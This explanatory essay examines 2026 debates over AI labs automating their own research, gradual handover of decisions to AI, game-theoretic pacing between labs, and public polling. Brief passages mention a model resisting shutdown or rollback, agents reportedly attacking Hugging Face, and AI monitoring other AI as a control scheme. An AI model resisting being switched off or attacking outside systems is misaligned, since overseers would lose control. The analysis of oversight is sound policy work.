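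The slide shows that somebody at Anthropic once used those words, but not how many people there agreed. Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation on the company's safety policy and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. Ball spoke to Axios on the record, but he said the view was extremely common "in AI safety circles", a much larger group than Anthropic's staff. The claim that it is common inside the company therefore depends on the unnamed sources. Mowshowitz thinks "top AI executives" mostly referred to a line that OpenAI often puts out. If he is right, some of the criticism came from a competitor.

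Dario Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He argued that even if that were true, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and that the same applies to government by AI.

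He then separated governing society from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said automation was often desirable and would save many lives, but had four reservations:

- AI that builds its successors too autonomously may improve faster than people can control or adjust to, so there may need to be limits on the process.
- Some uses of AI may destroy jobs so quickly that it makes sense to slow or stop them.
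- AI can help greatly with alignment research, but people may not be able to trust its work.
- People may prefer to do some things themselves, even if AI would do them better.

He said that society, governments, companies and individual consumers would each make some of these choices. He accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as Anthropic's. He also pointed out that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let its existing models be used for autonomous weapons, and said that no other AI company had done the same.

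Amodei's published work supports him on the main point, and Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, found nothing in Amodei's public statements that contradicts it. But the denial doesn't fully address the Axios report. Axios described a view among people at Anthropic about giving up *some* decisions, whereas Amodei denied that he personally wanted AI to govern, so they could both be right.

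*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues instead that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such AI at all. It also quotes a February interview in which Amodei suggested that representative governments might help write Claude's constitution, the principles that guide the model's behaviour. He said he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. This is hard to reconcile with his argument in November that people should never give up legitimacy for efficiency.

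The distinction between governing and automating tasks addresses the fear that Anthropic plans to put AI in charge. It is a weaker response to Ball's scenario, in which people hand over control solely by automating tasks. Nobody votes for government by AI, and the managers of the furniture company simply automate one job after another. Amodei's first two reservations suggest that he sees some of this danger, although he doesn't describe a point at which many automated tasks add up to a handover.

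His complaint about slogans fairly described what companies were selling. OpenAI and Anthropic both release models that can do more on their own than the previous ones, and both want to automate research. Five days later OpenAI proposed a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. If the industry adopted it, the limit would eventually change what OpenAI built, but in November it was only a proposal.

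### Whether there is a stable alternative

Mowshowitz doesn't like handover either, but says that apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is worse or would soon break down. He quotes "roon", a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who thinks that handover is easy to oppose in principle. But roon says that in practice the organisations that commit themselves to AI have done best, and that they end up giving more and more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals.

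As an alternative, Boaz Barak proposes using AI to monitor other AI. People would keep control of the aligned systems, which would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to prevent them from becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but notes that the plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Parekh would prefer billions of AIs working for eight billion people to one or two that run everything. Having many AIs would make it harder for any single one to take over. But it wouldn't stop competition from pushing people out of decisions, and might make that worse, since each person's AI would compete with everyone else's. Alexander's point about the army would also still apply.

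A law that kept people in charge of certain decisions would remove the advantage of replacing them, as in the example of the 3% cost, but only where the law applied. A country without the law could undercut the others, so governments would need an international agreement. A ban on building superintelligence would need one too, because any country or company that broke it could gain a great deal. Mowshowitz's exception is therefore not obviously more stable than the plans he rejects. Its advantage is that inspectors could probably find a very large training run more easily than find out who really makes the decisions in millions of companies.

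Other critics reject the choice between a godlike AI and a ban. *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* argues that asking whether "machine gods" will be good or evil leaves out most of what people need to know about AI, and that neither the hopeful nor the disastrous version is convincing. If that is right, Alexander's strongest arrangement will never be available, and there may be no superintelligence to ban. Ball's argument would still hold, because it requires only AI that runs companies better than people do.

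Mowshowitz says his conclusion holds as far as he can tell, and that it would be very good if somebody found a better plan. People have only recently begun to argue about handover in these terms, so the lack of a known solution is weak evidence that none exists. An arrangement that would eventually fail could be worth having if it lasted long enough for people to find a better one. But limits that might hold for decades if progress were slow could fail within a few years if AI research ran ten times faster.

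## The case for laboratories deciding and declaring where they are heading

There are four arguments for a laboratory saying what future it wants, even though nobody yet has a convincing plan for keeping people in charge of AI far more capable than they are. Without a stated aim, the laboratory may drift toward a future nobody wanted. Outsiders have less to judge it by, and the people its work affects can't accept or refuse a plan they haven't heard. Its rivals also can't tell whether it would be safe for them to slow down.

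### Drift

Dean Ball opens the lecture that OpenAI published with the worry that people make decisions about AI one emergency at a time. In October 2026 the emergency was a set of serious flaws that AI systems had found in the core software of the internet, and he expects another capability to cause the next emergency soon. He warns that people could reach an overall result they don't want "even if we made wise decisions at every step along the way".

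In a hypothetical laboratory, each round of automation makes research 10% faster but reduces the share of it that staff can explain by 5%. The managers may consider each round a fair trade. After 20 rounds, the research is 6.7 times as fast, and staff who could once explain all of it can explain about 36%. The managers might have rejected this combined result if they had seen it at the start.

This happens only if the managers judge each round by itself, which is arguably unwise, but organisations often decide this way. Different teams approve different changes, managers leave, and their replacements take the present arrangement as normal. A declared aim gives all of them the same standard for judging each change.

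Laboratories could commit to a limit instead of a full destination. If the laboratory had promised that staff would always be able to explain at least 70% of the research, it would have had to stop after six rounds. Drift is therefore as good a reason to commit to a limit as to a destination, provided somebody can measure what is being limited.

Ball thinks the technology industry has plenty of visions, with people already building robots, flying cars and fusion reactors, but lacks a positive account of the institutions that would go with them. OpenAI has a team working on this. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) launched its blog in August by asking how free society should change to preserve individual rights and agency. But the posts give only their authors' views, so the company can employ people to think about the destination without adopting any of their answers.

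Mowshowitz is harsher. He thinks most laboratory leaders know that a handover is unwanted but offer nothing better than vague talk of doing something democratic, and hope that people and wiser AIs will work it out later. He calls this "The Plan is No Plan". In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) had already invited any AI company with a better plan to tell him about it.

This is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which has at least proposed limits. But it has mostly described what it would refuse to do, without explaining what would hold back the competitive pressure to do it anyway. Declaring an aim would make such gaps easier to see, but it wouldn't fill them. Mowshowitz went further in his weekly newsletter in December, concluding that people who can't think of a good plan for even an aligned superintelligence shouldn't keep trying to build one. A laboratory that published "we don't know where this should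 lead" would answer his complaint about vagueness but would still be proceeding without an aim.

### Accountability

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, their job would include checking whether a company follows the practices it claims to. So how much the evaluators can check depends partly on how much the company has claimed.

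Suppose an evaluator finds that a laboratory has cut the number of people reviewing its experiments from 1,000 to 200 and given the rest of the work to AI agents. If the laboratory has promised that people will understand and approve every decision to train a successor, the evaluator can ask who approved the last one and on what evidence. If it has promised an automated laboratory by 2029, the cut is a sign of progress toward that goal. If it has promised nothing, it can say the change made it more efficient, and the evaluator has no agreed standard for disputing the claim.

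The wording of a commitment matters a great deal, because a company that promises to benefit humanity can cite almost anything as proof. When Amodei published his proposal, Congressman Ted Lieu asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future. A company that made this more specific commitment could prove it with regular drills, at least for its present models.

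Outsiders can check conduct against legal rules as well as stated aims. A food inspector, for example, can close a dirty kitchen without asking what the owner hopes to achieve. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that another congressman, Ro Khanna, called for a ban on self-improving AI, mandatory liability and criminal penalties, none of which would require a laboratory to declare anything. Stated aims matter most where no law applies yet, and in late 2026 that includes most of what happens inside an automated laboratory.

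A company that expects people to hold it to its commitments also has a reason to choose easy ones. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as evidence that a laboratory will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. An auditor would therefore need the authority to say when a company's aims are too weak, as well as when it fails to meet them.

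### Consent

People can refuse to support a laboratory's aim only if they know what it is. Employees can then leave, investors can sell their shares and customers can cancel. They also need to know early, because turning down a job offer is much easier than resigning after four years.

Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's recollection about his own company, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Still, job candidates could plausibly put pressure on companies this way, over a declared trajectory as well as a particular practice.

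Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public on 19 November 2026. Buyers could read the prospectus, but the phrase "closing the loop" left it unclear whether people would keep directing the research. Some investors might want to own part of the company only if people stayed in charge, and a plain statement of Anthropic's intentions would have let them decide whether to buy.

Consent is harder to get from the public. Khanna compared AI executives to priests who speak Latin so that nobody else can understand them, and a declaration in plain language would help people understand. But a citizen who dislikes the plan has no shares to sell and no job at the company to quit, and can't escape the effects of superintelligence by avoiding the company's products. A company also doesn't get people's consent by publishing a plan and hearing no objection.

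Citizens can vote for somebody who will regulate the company. Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, answered an Amodei essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." But a published aim gives voters and legislators something definite to approve, change or forbid, so a blog post can help produce a law.

### Coordination

Rivals also read these declarations. Suppose two laboratories must each choose between pacing, which means deliberately slowing their most advanced work, and racing. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a laboratory's business and safety combined. The first number in each cell is the first laboratory's payoff.

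| | Second laboratory paces | Second laboratory races |
|---|---|---|
| **First laboratory paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First laboratory races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both laboratories do best if both pace themselves. If one paces itself while the other races, the slower one gets a payoff of 0, because it loses its business and the dangerous system is built anyway. The one that races gets 3, because it wins the market but has to rush its safety work.

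Let *p* be the probability, in the first laboratory's view, that the second will pace. Pacing then gives the first laboratory an expected payoff of 4*p*. Racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be greater than 2/3. (At exactly 2/3 the two choices are equally good.)

If the first laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will pace, pacing is worth 2 and racing 2.5. It races, and so does a rival that thinks the same way, although both would rather pace together. If the rival then declares that it will pace, and the first laboratory's estimate rises to 80%, pacing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. The declaration has made pacing the better choice without any law or penalty.

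The declaration only works if the first laboratory believes it, though, and that laboratory has some reason for doubt. Even a rival that has already decided to race gains by persuading others to pace, since it gets 3 instead of 2. A declaration alone may therefore be weak evidence that the rival will pace.

A declaration is better evidence if making it requires a sacrifice. An honest laboratory gains 2 if its declaration leads both laboratories to pace instead of race, while the bluffer gains only 1. If the declaration reduces its maker's payoff by 1.5, only the honest laboratory has a reason to make it. Anthropic may have made such a sacrifice when it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. But rivals would need some way to confirm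 the delay, and better security may have made up for part of Anthropic's sacrifice.

With more laboratories, trust has to be much higher. If a laboratory has three rivals that decide independently, and any one of them could spoil the benefits of pacing, it must believe each is about 87% likely to pace to be 2/3 confident that all three will.

All this assumes that a laboratory would rather pace with its rivals than beat them. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the world economy. Racing now gives 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Pacing is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + 3*p*, which requires *p* to be greater than 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the laboratory races even if it is certain that its rival will pace. A declaration that requires a sacrifice doesn't help either, because a bluffer now gains 3 by deceiving its rival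 and would sacrifice more to look sincere than an honest laboratory would.

Enforcement can change this. A penalty of 2 for racing alone reduces the payoff from 5 to 3 and restores the first game, in which declarations can work. A penalty of 2 for racing under any circumstances is stronger. Racing is then worth 3*p* and pacing 4*p*, so pacing is better whenever there is any chance the rival will pace. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalty must double to have the same effect.

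Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes enforce an agreement themselves. Suppose two laboratories each get 4 per round while they keep an agreement to pace their research. If one breaks it, that laboratory gets 5 once, but its rival then races in every later round and both get 2. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the chance of each further round is at least one in three. An intelligence explosion could remove this incentive, because a laboratory that expected one successful race to put it permanently ahead would not fear retaliation in later rounds.

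Which game the laboratories are in depends partly on what they believe. A laboratory that thinks it could easily lose control of its own AI by racing alone should value racing alone at much less than 5. The laboratories' public statements fit the first game better. When Amodei called for pacing in September, Altman said that he agreed, and OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access for outside evaluators. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face, which gave both companies the same reason to support pacing, and letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession than slowing down.

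Mowshowitz wants Amodei, who calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone relevant. If a chief executive answered that question, his rivals would learn whether he keeps going because he fears them or whether reassurance would not be enough to stop him.

A useful declaration would also state what triggers the slowdown. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. If laboratories agree on the trigger beforehand, they don't have to guess from a rival's tone whether it is about to slow down. Amodei has said that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. On 30 November he proposed legislation that might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful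 new model to build its successors. Unlike a declaration, such a law could penalize the laboratories it covers for not complying.

### What a declaration could contain

People who ask laboratories to choose a destination seldom have one to propose. The Harvard Salient complained that Ball's positive vision amounted to people using AI to ask bolder questions and learn more. The philosopher William MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people were "careening towards this vision that is just a void", and admitted that he had no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like.

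In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research nonprofit where he works, MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate state he calls "viatopia", a society that hasn't reached its final form but is heading for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up.

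MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim straight for it, but later generations have usually found their ideals appalling. Others solve the most urgent problem, then the next, without any picture of where society should go (Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering). MacAskill likes much about that approach, but he thinks superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and people will need a way to decide which to solve first.

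MacAskill describes viatopia using John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. He suggests that societies also have primary goods, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society to steer, including keeping many futures possible, giving better arguments a chance to win, and being stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

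The list is provisional, and its parts can conflict. Abundance is a reason to automate research quickly and a low risk of catastrophe is a reason to wait, but MacAskill gives them no weights, so the list doesn't yet settle the question of speed that he says piecemeal reform can't answer. It is more useful as a source of promises that people with different ideals could all accept. These are made-up examples of what a laboratory might take from it:

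| Condition | Possible promise | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low risk of catastrophe | Outside evaluators must accept the safety evidence before each major training run | Starting a run without their acceptance |
| Many futures stay possible | The laboratory will always be able to go back to an earlier model | Failing a yearly drill |
| Better arguments can win | The laboratory will publish its plans 90 days before AI leads the design of a successor | Giving less notice |
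| Less destructive competition | The laboratory will pace if named rivals do, and let inspectors confirm it | Refusing inspection after the rivals have agreed to it |

None of these promises requires people to agree on the best society. Each helps keep a bad choice reversible or gives people time to object before the laboratory makes it.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord earlier promoted a more specific proposal, the "long reflection", which MacAskill now treats as one possible form of viatopia. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord's description from his book *The Precipice*, in which humanity, once safe from destroying itself, would take its time to decide which future would best fulfil its potential. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, a short time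 for a civilisation that might last billions of years. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) lists suggested lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years.

MacAskill also thought it would be reckless, in the meantime, to tell obedient AIs, even very clever ones, to work out what is right and then do it, because this would close off other options. He would rather have them supply arguments and leave the judging to people, perhaps with a very gradual transfer of decisions to AI. This is a clearer statement about handing decisions to AI than most laboratories have made.

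Reaching such a period could require making the decisions it is supposed to examine. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that ending the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, or one dominant power with all the weapons, and that either would be hard to undo. He also expects somebody to break the agreement to wait. If the first group to settle the galaxy gains enough, each group has a reason to leave before the others do, as in the two-laboratory game when racing alone is worth 5. Preventing this might take authoritarian institutions. Stocker considers the reply that a powerful enough computer could finish the reflection in days, but people would still have to avoid an irreversible mistake during the years it took to build.

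Robin Hanson, an economist, thinks stopping irreversible change for centuries would need a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented a few great disasters. People might get used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. A shorter pause on a few irreversible steps would avoid much of this danger, and viatopia doesn't require anyone to stop everything else for centuries.

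But neither proposal specifies who would govern in the meantime. MacAskill said in the early interviews that how to structure the long reflection needed much more work, and his account of viatopia calls for good ways of making decisions without specifying who would set them up or who could overrule whom. Somebody would have to decide which steps were irreversible and stop a company that disagreed. A laboratory can't settle this for the whole world, and whether a private company should try is a separate objection. But it can name a court, regulator or other outside body that it would obey if ordered to stop. If it adopted viatopia as its aim without naming one, it would in practice be keeping the decision for itself.

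## The case against laboratories declaring a destination

A published destination would still be one company's choice. Some critics think no company has the right to make that choice, and others think nobody knows enough to make it well. Publishing the destination could also do harm by encouraging rivals to hurry or by giving the company free advertising.

### Who has the right to choose

In his November reply to Axios, Amodei called for governments, society, companies and individuals to share decisions about how much AI does by itself, according to CIOL. If he is right, a laboratory that picks a destination for humanity is making decisions that belong partly to others.

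He did not say who should make which decisions. Passengers can decide whether to ride in a driverless car, and governments whether to allow it on the road. But in late 2026 the laboratories made nearly all the decisions about how much of the next AI to let the current one design.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete, argues that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether they want it. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, convened about 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution. The author calls this little more than "market research" because Anthropic decides what to do with the answers. He also asks Amodei whether any public would choose recursive self-improvement in a referendum or a citizens' assembly.

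The post also quotes a September interview in which CBS asked Amodei whether he would give the technology up to the government. He said he would to "the right combination of governments", then spoke more cautiously of "some kind of joint governance", which would take years to set up. Yet he has written that AI equal to his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year. If both estimates are right, the technology will exist before the institutions meant to govern it. His reluctance to hand it to one government is fair, since a government could abuse it as easily as a company could.

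### What the public wants

Nobody has held such a referendum, but pollsters have asked Americans similar questions since 2023. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported an early poll that YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, summarised a longer survey in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

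In 2026, poll questions came closer to policy. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a poll on the bill to outlaw superintelligence. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between rival policies. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a poll on whether companies should build superintelligence at all. Three other polls asked about the speed of AI development: Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an Associated Press-NORC survey reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

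| Date | Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI Policy Institute and YouGov (Vox) | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% of voters said yes |
| 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI development proceed? | 64% never, or not until proven safe and controllable; 5% as quickly as possible |
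| 17 to 23 February 2026 | Pew Research Center | Adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| 10 to 11 June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Required safeguards, or either no regulation or a ban? | Safeguards won every pairing |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress (Common Dreams) | More than 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
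| Published 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | What should US companies do about the pace of AI? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| End of September 2026 | Bryson Gillette (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |
| Published 8 October 2026 | AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | Adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

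Most Americans in these polls opposed building superintelligence now, but their answers depended heavily on the options they were given. Data for Progress asked about a pause and a ban together, so some of its 68% may have wanted only the pause. When the AI Policy Institute offered required safeguards as an alternative, voters preferred them to a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. People wanted AI development to slow down but very few wanted it to stop, partly because most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

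The 64% in the 2025 survey also combines two views. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30% wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI, so the other 34% would accept it if it were proven safe first. Before answering, respondents read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or even weeks. That may have alarmed some of them, though the text also mentioned enormous possible benefits.

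The polls on speed also don't establish a trend. Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share saying that AI was moving too fast, but Pew recorded many more people as unsure. So among those who gave an opinion, the share was 75% in Pew's February poll and 65% in AP-NORC's.

People may also hold these views without acting on them. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the November midterms, voters did approve about 33 local measures to restrict data centres, out of roughly 45 data-centre measures on the ballot. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes those votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

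The survey answers support the critics more clearly on who should decide. Bryson Gillette's respondents put technology companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% agreed that one aim of AI companies in encouraging the use of AI was to give themselves more power.

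Petitions support the same conclusion, although their signatories are self-selected and can't represent the public. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists five Nobel laureates, Steve Wozniak and the former national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories. Clark reports that about 1,337 industry employees, including senior people at all the major Western laboratories, also asked the US government to help them pace AI progress.

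A laboratory can reply that it chooses a direction through what it builds even if it never declares one, so silence doesn't give the choice back to the public. It could publish its destination as a proposal and promise not to start on the parts that affect everyone until a legislature or regulator approves them. This is a good answer if the laboratory waits, but if it keeps building during the debate, the decision may come too late to matter.

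### Steps instead of end states

Even if a company had the public's permission to choose a destination, it would have to know which one to choose. Two arguments about social reform, both much older than modern AI, suggest it couldn't know enough.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper criticised "utopian engineering", the attempt to rebuild society to fit a chosen ideal. He thought no scientific method could show which ideal was right, so people who disagreed might resort to force. The work would also take so long that ideals might change before it was finished. And reformers would alter so much at once that they couldn't tell which change had caused which result. He preferred piecemeal engineering, because reformers who tackle one urgent evil at a time can compare the results with their expectations.

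The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), by looking at how officials work. Lindblom thought nobody has the information, time or agreed values to rank all the relevant goals, examine every possible policy and pick the best one for a complicated problem. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one and adjust. They can agree on a policy without agreeing about its aims. American liberals and conservatives could both support extending old-age insurance, for example, because liberals wanted stronger welfare programmes and conservatives wanted to reduce union demands for private pensions.

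A laboratory that followed this advice would automate one part of its research and look at the results before deciding whether to automate the next. People who want very different futures could agree to let AI fix bugs without having to describe a good society in 2050.

Trying a step and seeing what happens works much better when people can undo it. Suppose a step has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of failing. If the laboratory can reverse a failure and lose only 5, the step is worth 8.5 on average. If a failure is permanent and means a loss of 100, the step is worth −1 on average, so trying it is a mistake.

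People also have to notice a failure before they build on it, which gets harder as research speeds up. A laboratory may use a flawed model to help build several more before its staff find the flaw.

Some steps in automating research are easy to reverse. A laboratory can stop using AI to write code next week, provided its engineers still know how to write it themselves. It can return to an earlier model if it kept a copy and the present model doesn't resist. But it can't recall a model after publishing the weights for anyone to run, and it can't take back a discovery that rivals have learned.

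Yehezkel Dror, another scholar of government, objected in 1964 that muddling through is suitable only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and the problems, and the means of dealing with them, stay much the same. An automated laboratory would keep changing both the problems and the means. Lindblom pointed out in a 1979 follow-up that a fast series of small changes can transform a system sooner than an occasional large one. He meant this as a defence of small steps, but a laboratory could also drift this way into a future nobody chose.

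Ignorance is therefore a good reason not to fix a detailed end state, but a poor reason to proceed without any stated aim. A laboratory that knows too little to choose a destination also knows too little to take a step that would settle one permanently. It needs a way to tell which steps are reversible and a stricter rule for those that aren't. Popper allowed that a piecemeal reformer might have an ideal society in mind, and under MacAskill's viatopia people need only keep good futures possible.

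The bill from Sanders and Casar shows that restraints can also differ in how reversible they are. According to Landes, its pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and end once a federal review process was running, while its ban on superintelligence would last until Congress passed another law to undo it. Even that ban is reversible, unlike the creation of a superintelligence that resisted being switched off. But repeal wouldn't bring back anyone who had died in the meantime for want of a cure, so the size of the benefits still matters.

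### When a goal becomes a target

The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A laboratory's published goal could work similarly. Managers would buy chips and hire staff to meet the date, rivals would plan to get there sooner, and the result would seem to confirm that the goal was realistic. In the game between two laboratories, where each will pace only if it is confident enough that the other will, a rival's target date gives a laboratory reason to expect that rival to race.

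The computer chip industry is a precedent for a published forecast influencing the companies it describes. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. He later changed the interval to two years. By the 1990s the American chip industry was publishing roadmaps of what each new generation would require, and companies planned to keep up partly because they expected their competitors to. Nobody can say how much slower progress would have been without the prediction, since cheaper and faster chips were profitable anyway.

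The evidence is thinner in AI. OpenAI announced its research intern on schedule in September 2026. The target may have sped up the work, but the forecast may also have been good, or the definition loose enough to meet on time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax marketed a model as "self-evolving" in March 2026. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" on self-improvement. These examples show that laboratories have taken up the same language, but not that one company's announcement made another work faster.

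A declared goal may also persuade the public that resistance is pointless. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, although 64% wanted it developed only after proof of safety, or never. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quotes Avriel Epps, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, who thinks the underlying technology is here to stay but doesn't accept that it must become indispensable or replace people. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang, in a post announcing that "Superintelligence is arriving," also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

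Jack Clark has given the best reason for publishing anyway. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), he said Anthropic wanted to "socialize the concept" so that people would know what was coming, and wanted to involve lawmakers before recursive self-improvement became a common topic. If laboratories kept their dates secret, staff would still work towards them and rivals would still guess them. The public would lose the warning, and progress might slow only a little.

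Laboratories could also avoid much of the problem by publishing conditions instead of dates. A target such as "an automated researcher by March 2028" gives rivals a date to beat. If a laboratory instead committed to "an automated researcher once outside evaluators confirm that our staff can stop it", rivals who hurried to meet the same standard would make everyone safer.

### Declarations as advertising

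Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public and shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the timing led some observers to wonder whether the warning was a way to create excitement before the sale.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI progress, wrote that Anthropic's report was to some degree a "bait and switch". In *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, he said Anthropic had tried to frighten people about a loss of control but had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". He still thought its argument for slowing research deserved consideration. In a harsher comment quoted by Outlook Business, he said Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option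 it didn't plan to take, and called this an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric".

David Sacks had made a more political charge the previous autumn, when he was the White House's AI adviser. He accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was seeking rules that would suit it, and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic rejects the accusation. After the June report, Sacks wrote that the company compared AI to nuclear weapons, warned that self-improvement could end humanity and then raced ahead anyway. He said it wanted the government to save people from Anthropic itself.

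Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown. He believed Amodei wanted to proceed at full speed, and he saw "zero chance" of a slowdown in any case because Elon Musk would never agree to one. He also saw little cause for alarm, since he considered AI that writes more code useful but not a great leap.

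Sacks thought Anthropic's warnings were producing real rules, while Giansiracusa thought nothing would slow the leading companies. They could both be right if the rules burdened small companies and left the largest alone. Sacks also had his own political interest, since the administration he had advised opposed most AI regulation.

Anthropic had shares to sell, which affects how much to rely on its word but doesn't settle whether its warning is correct. The report gave outsiders little evidence beyond that word. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had independently audited Anthropic's internal figures, although the company admitted that its number for code output overstated the real gain.

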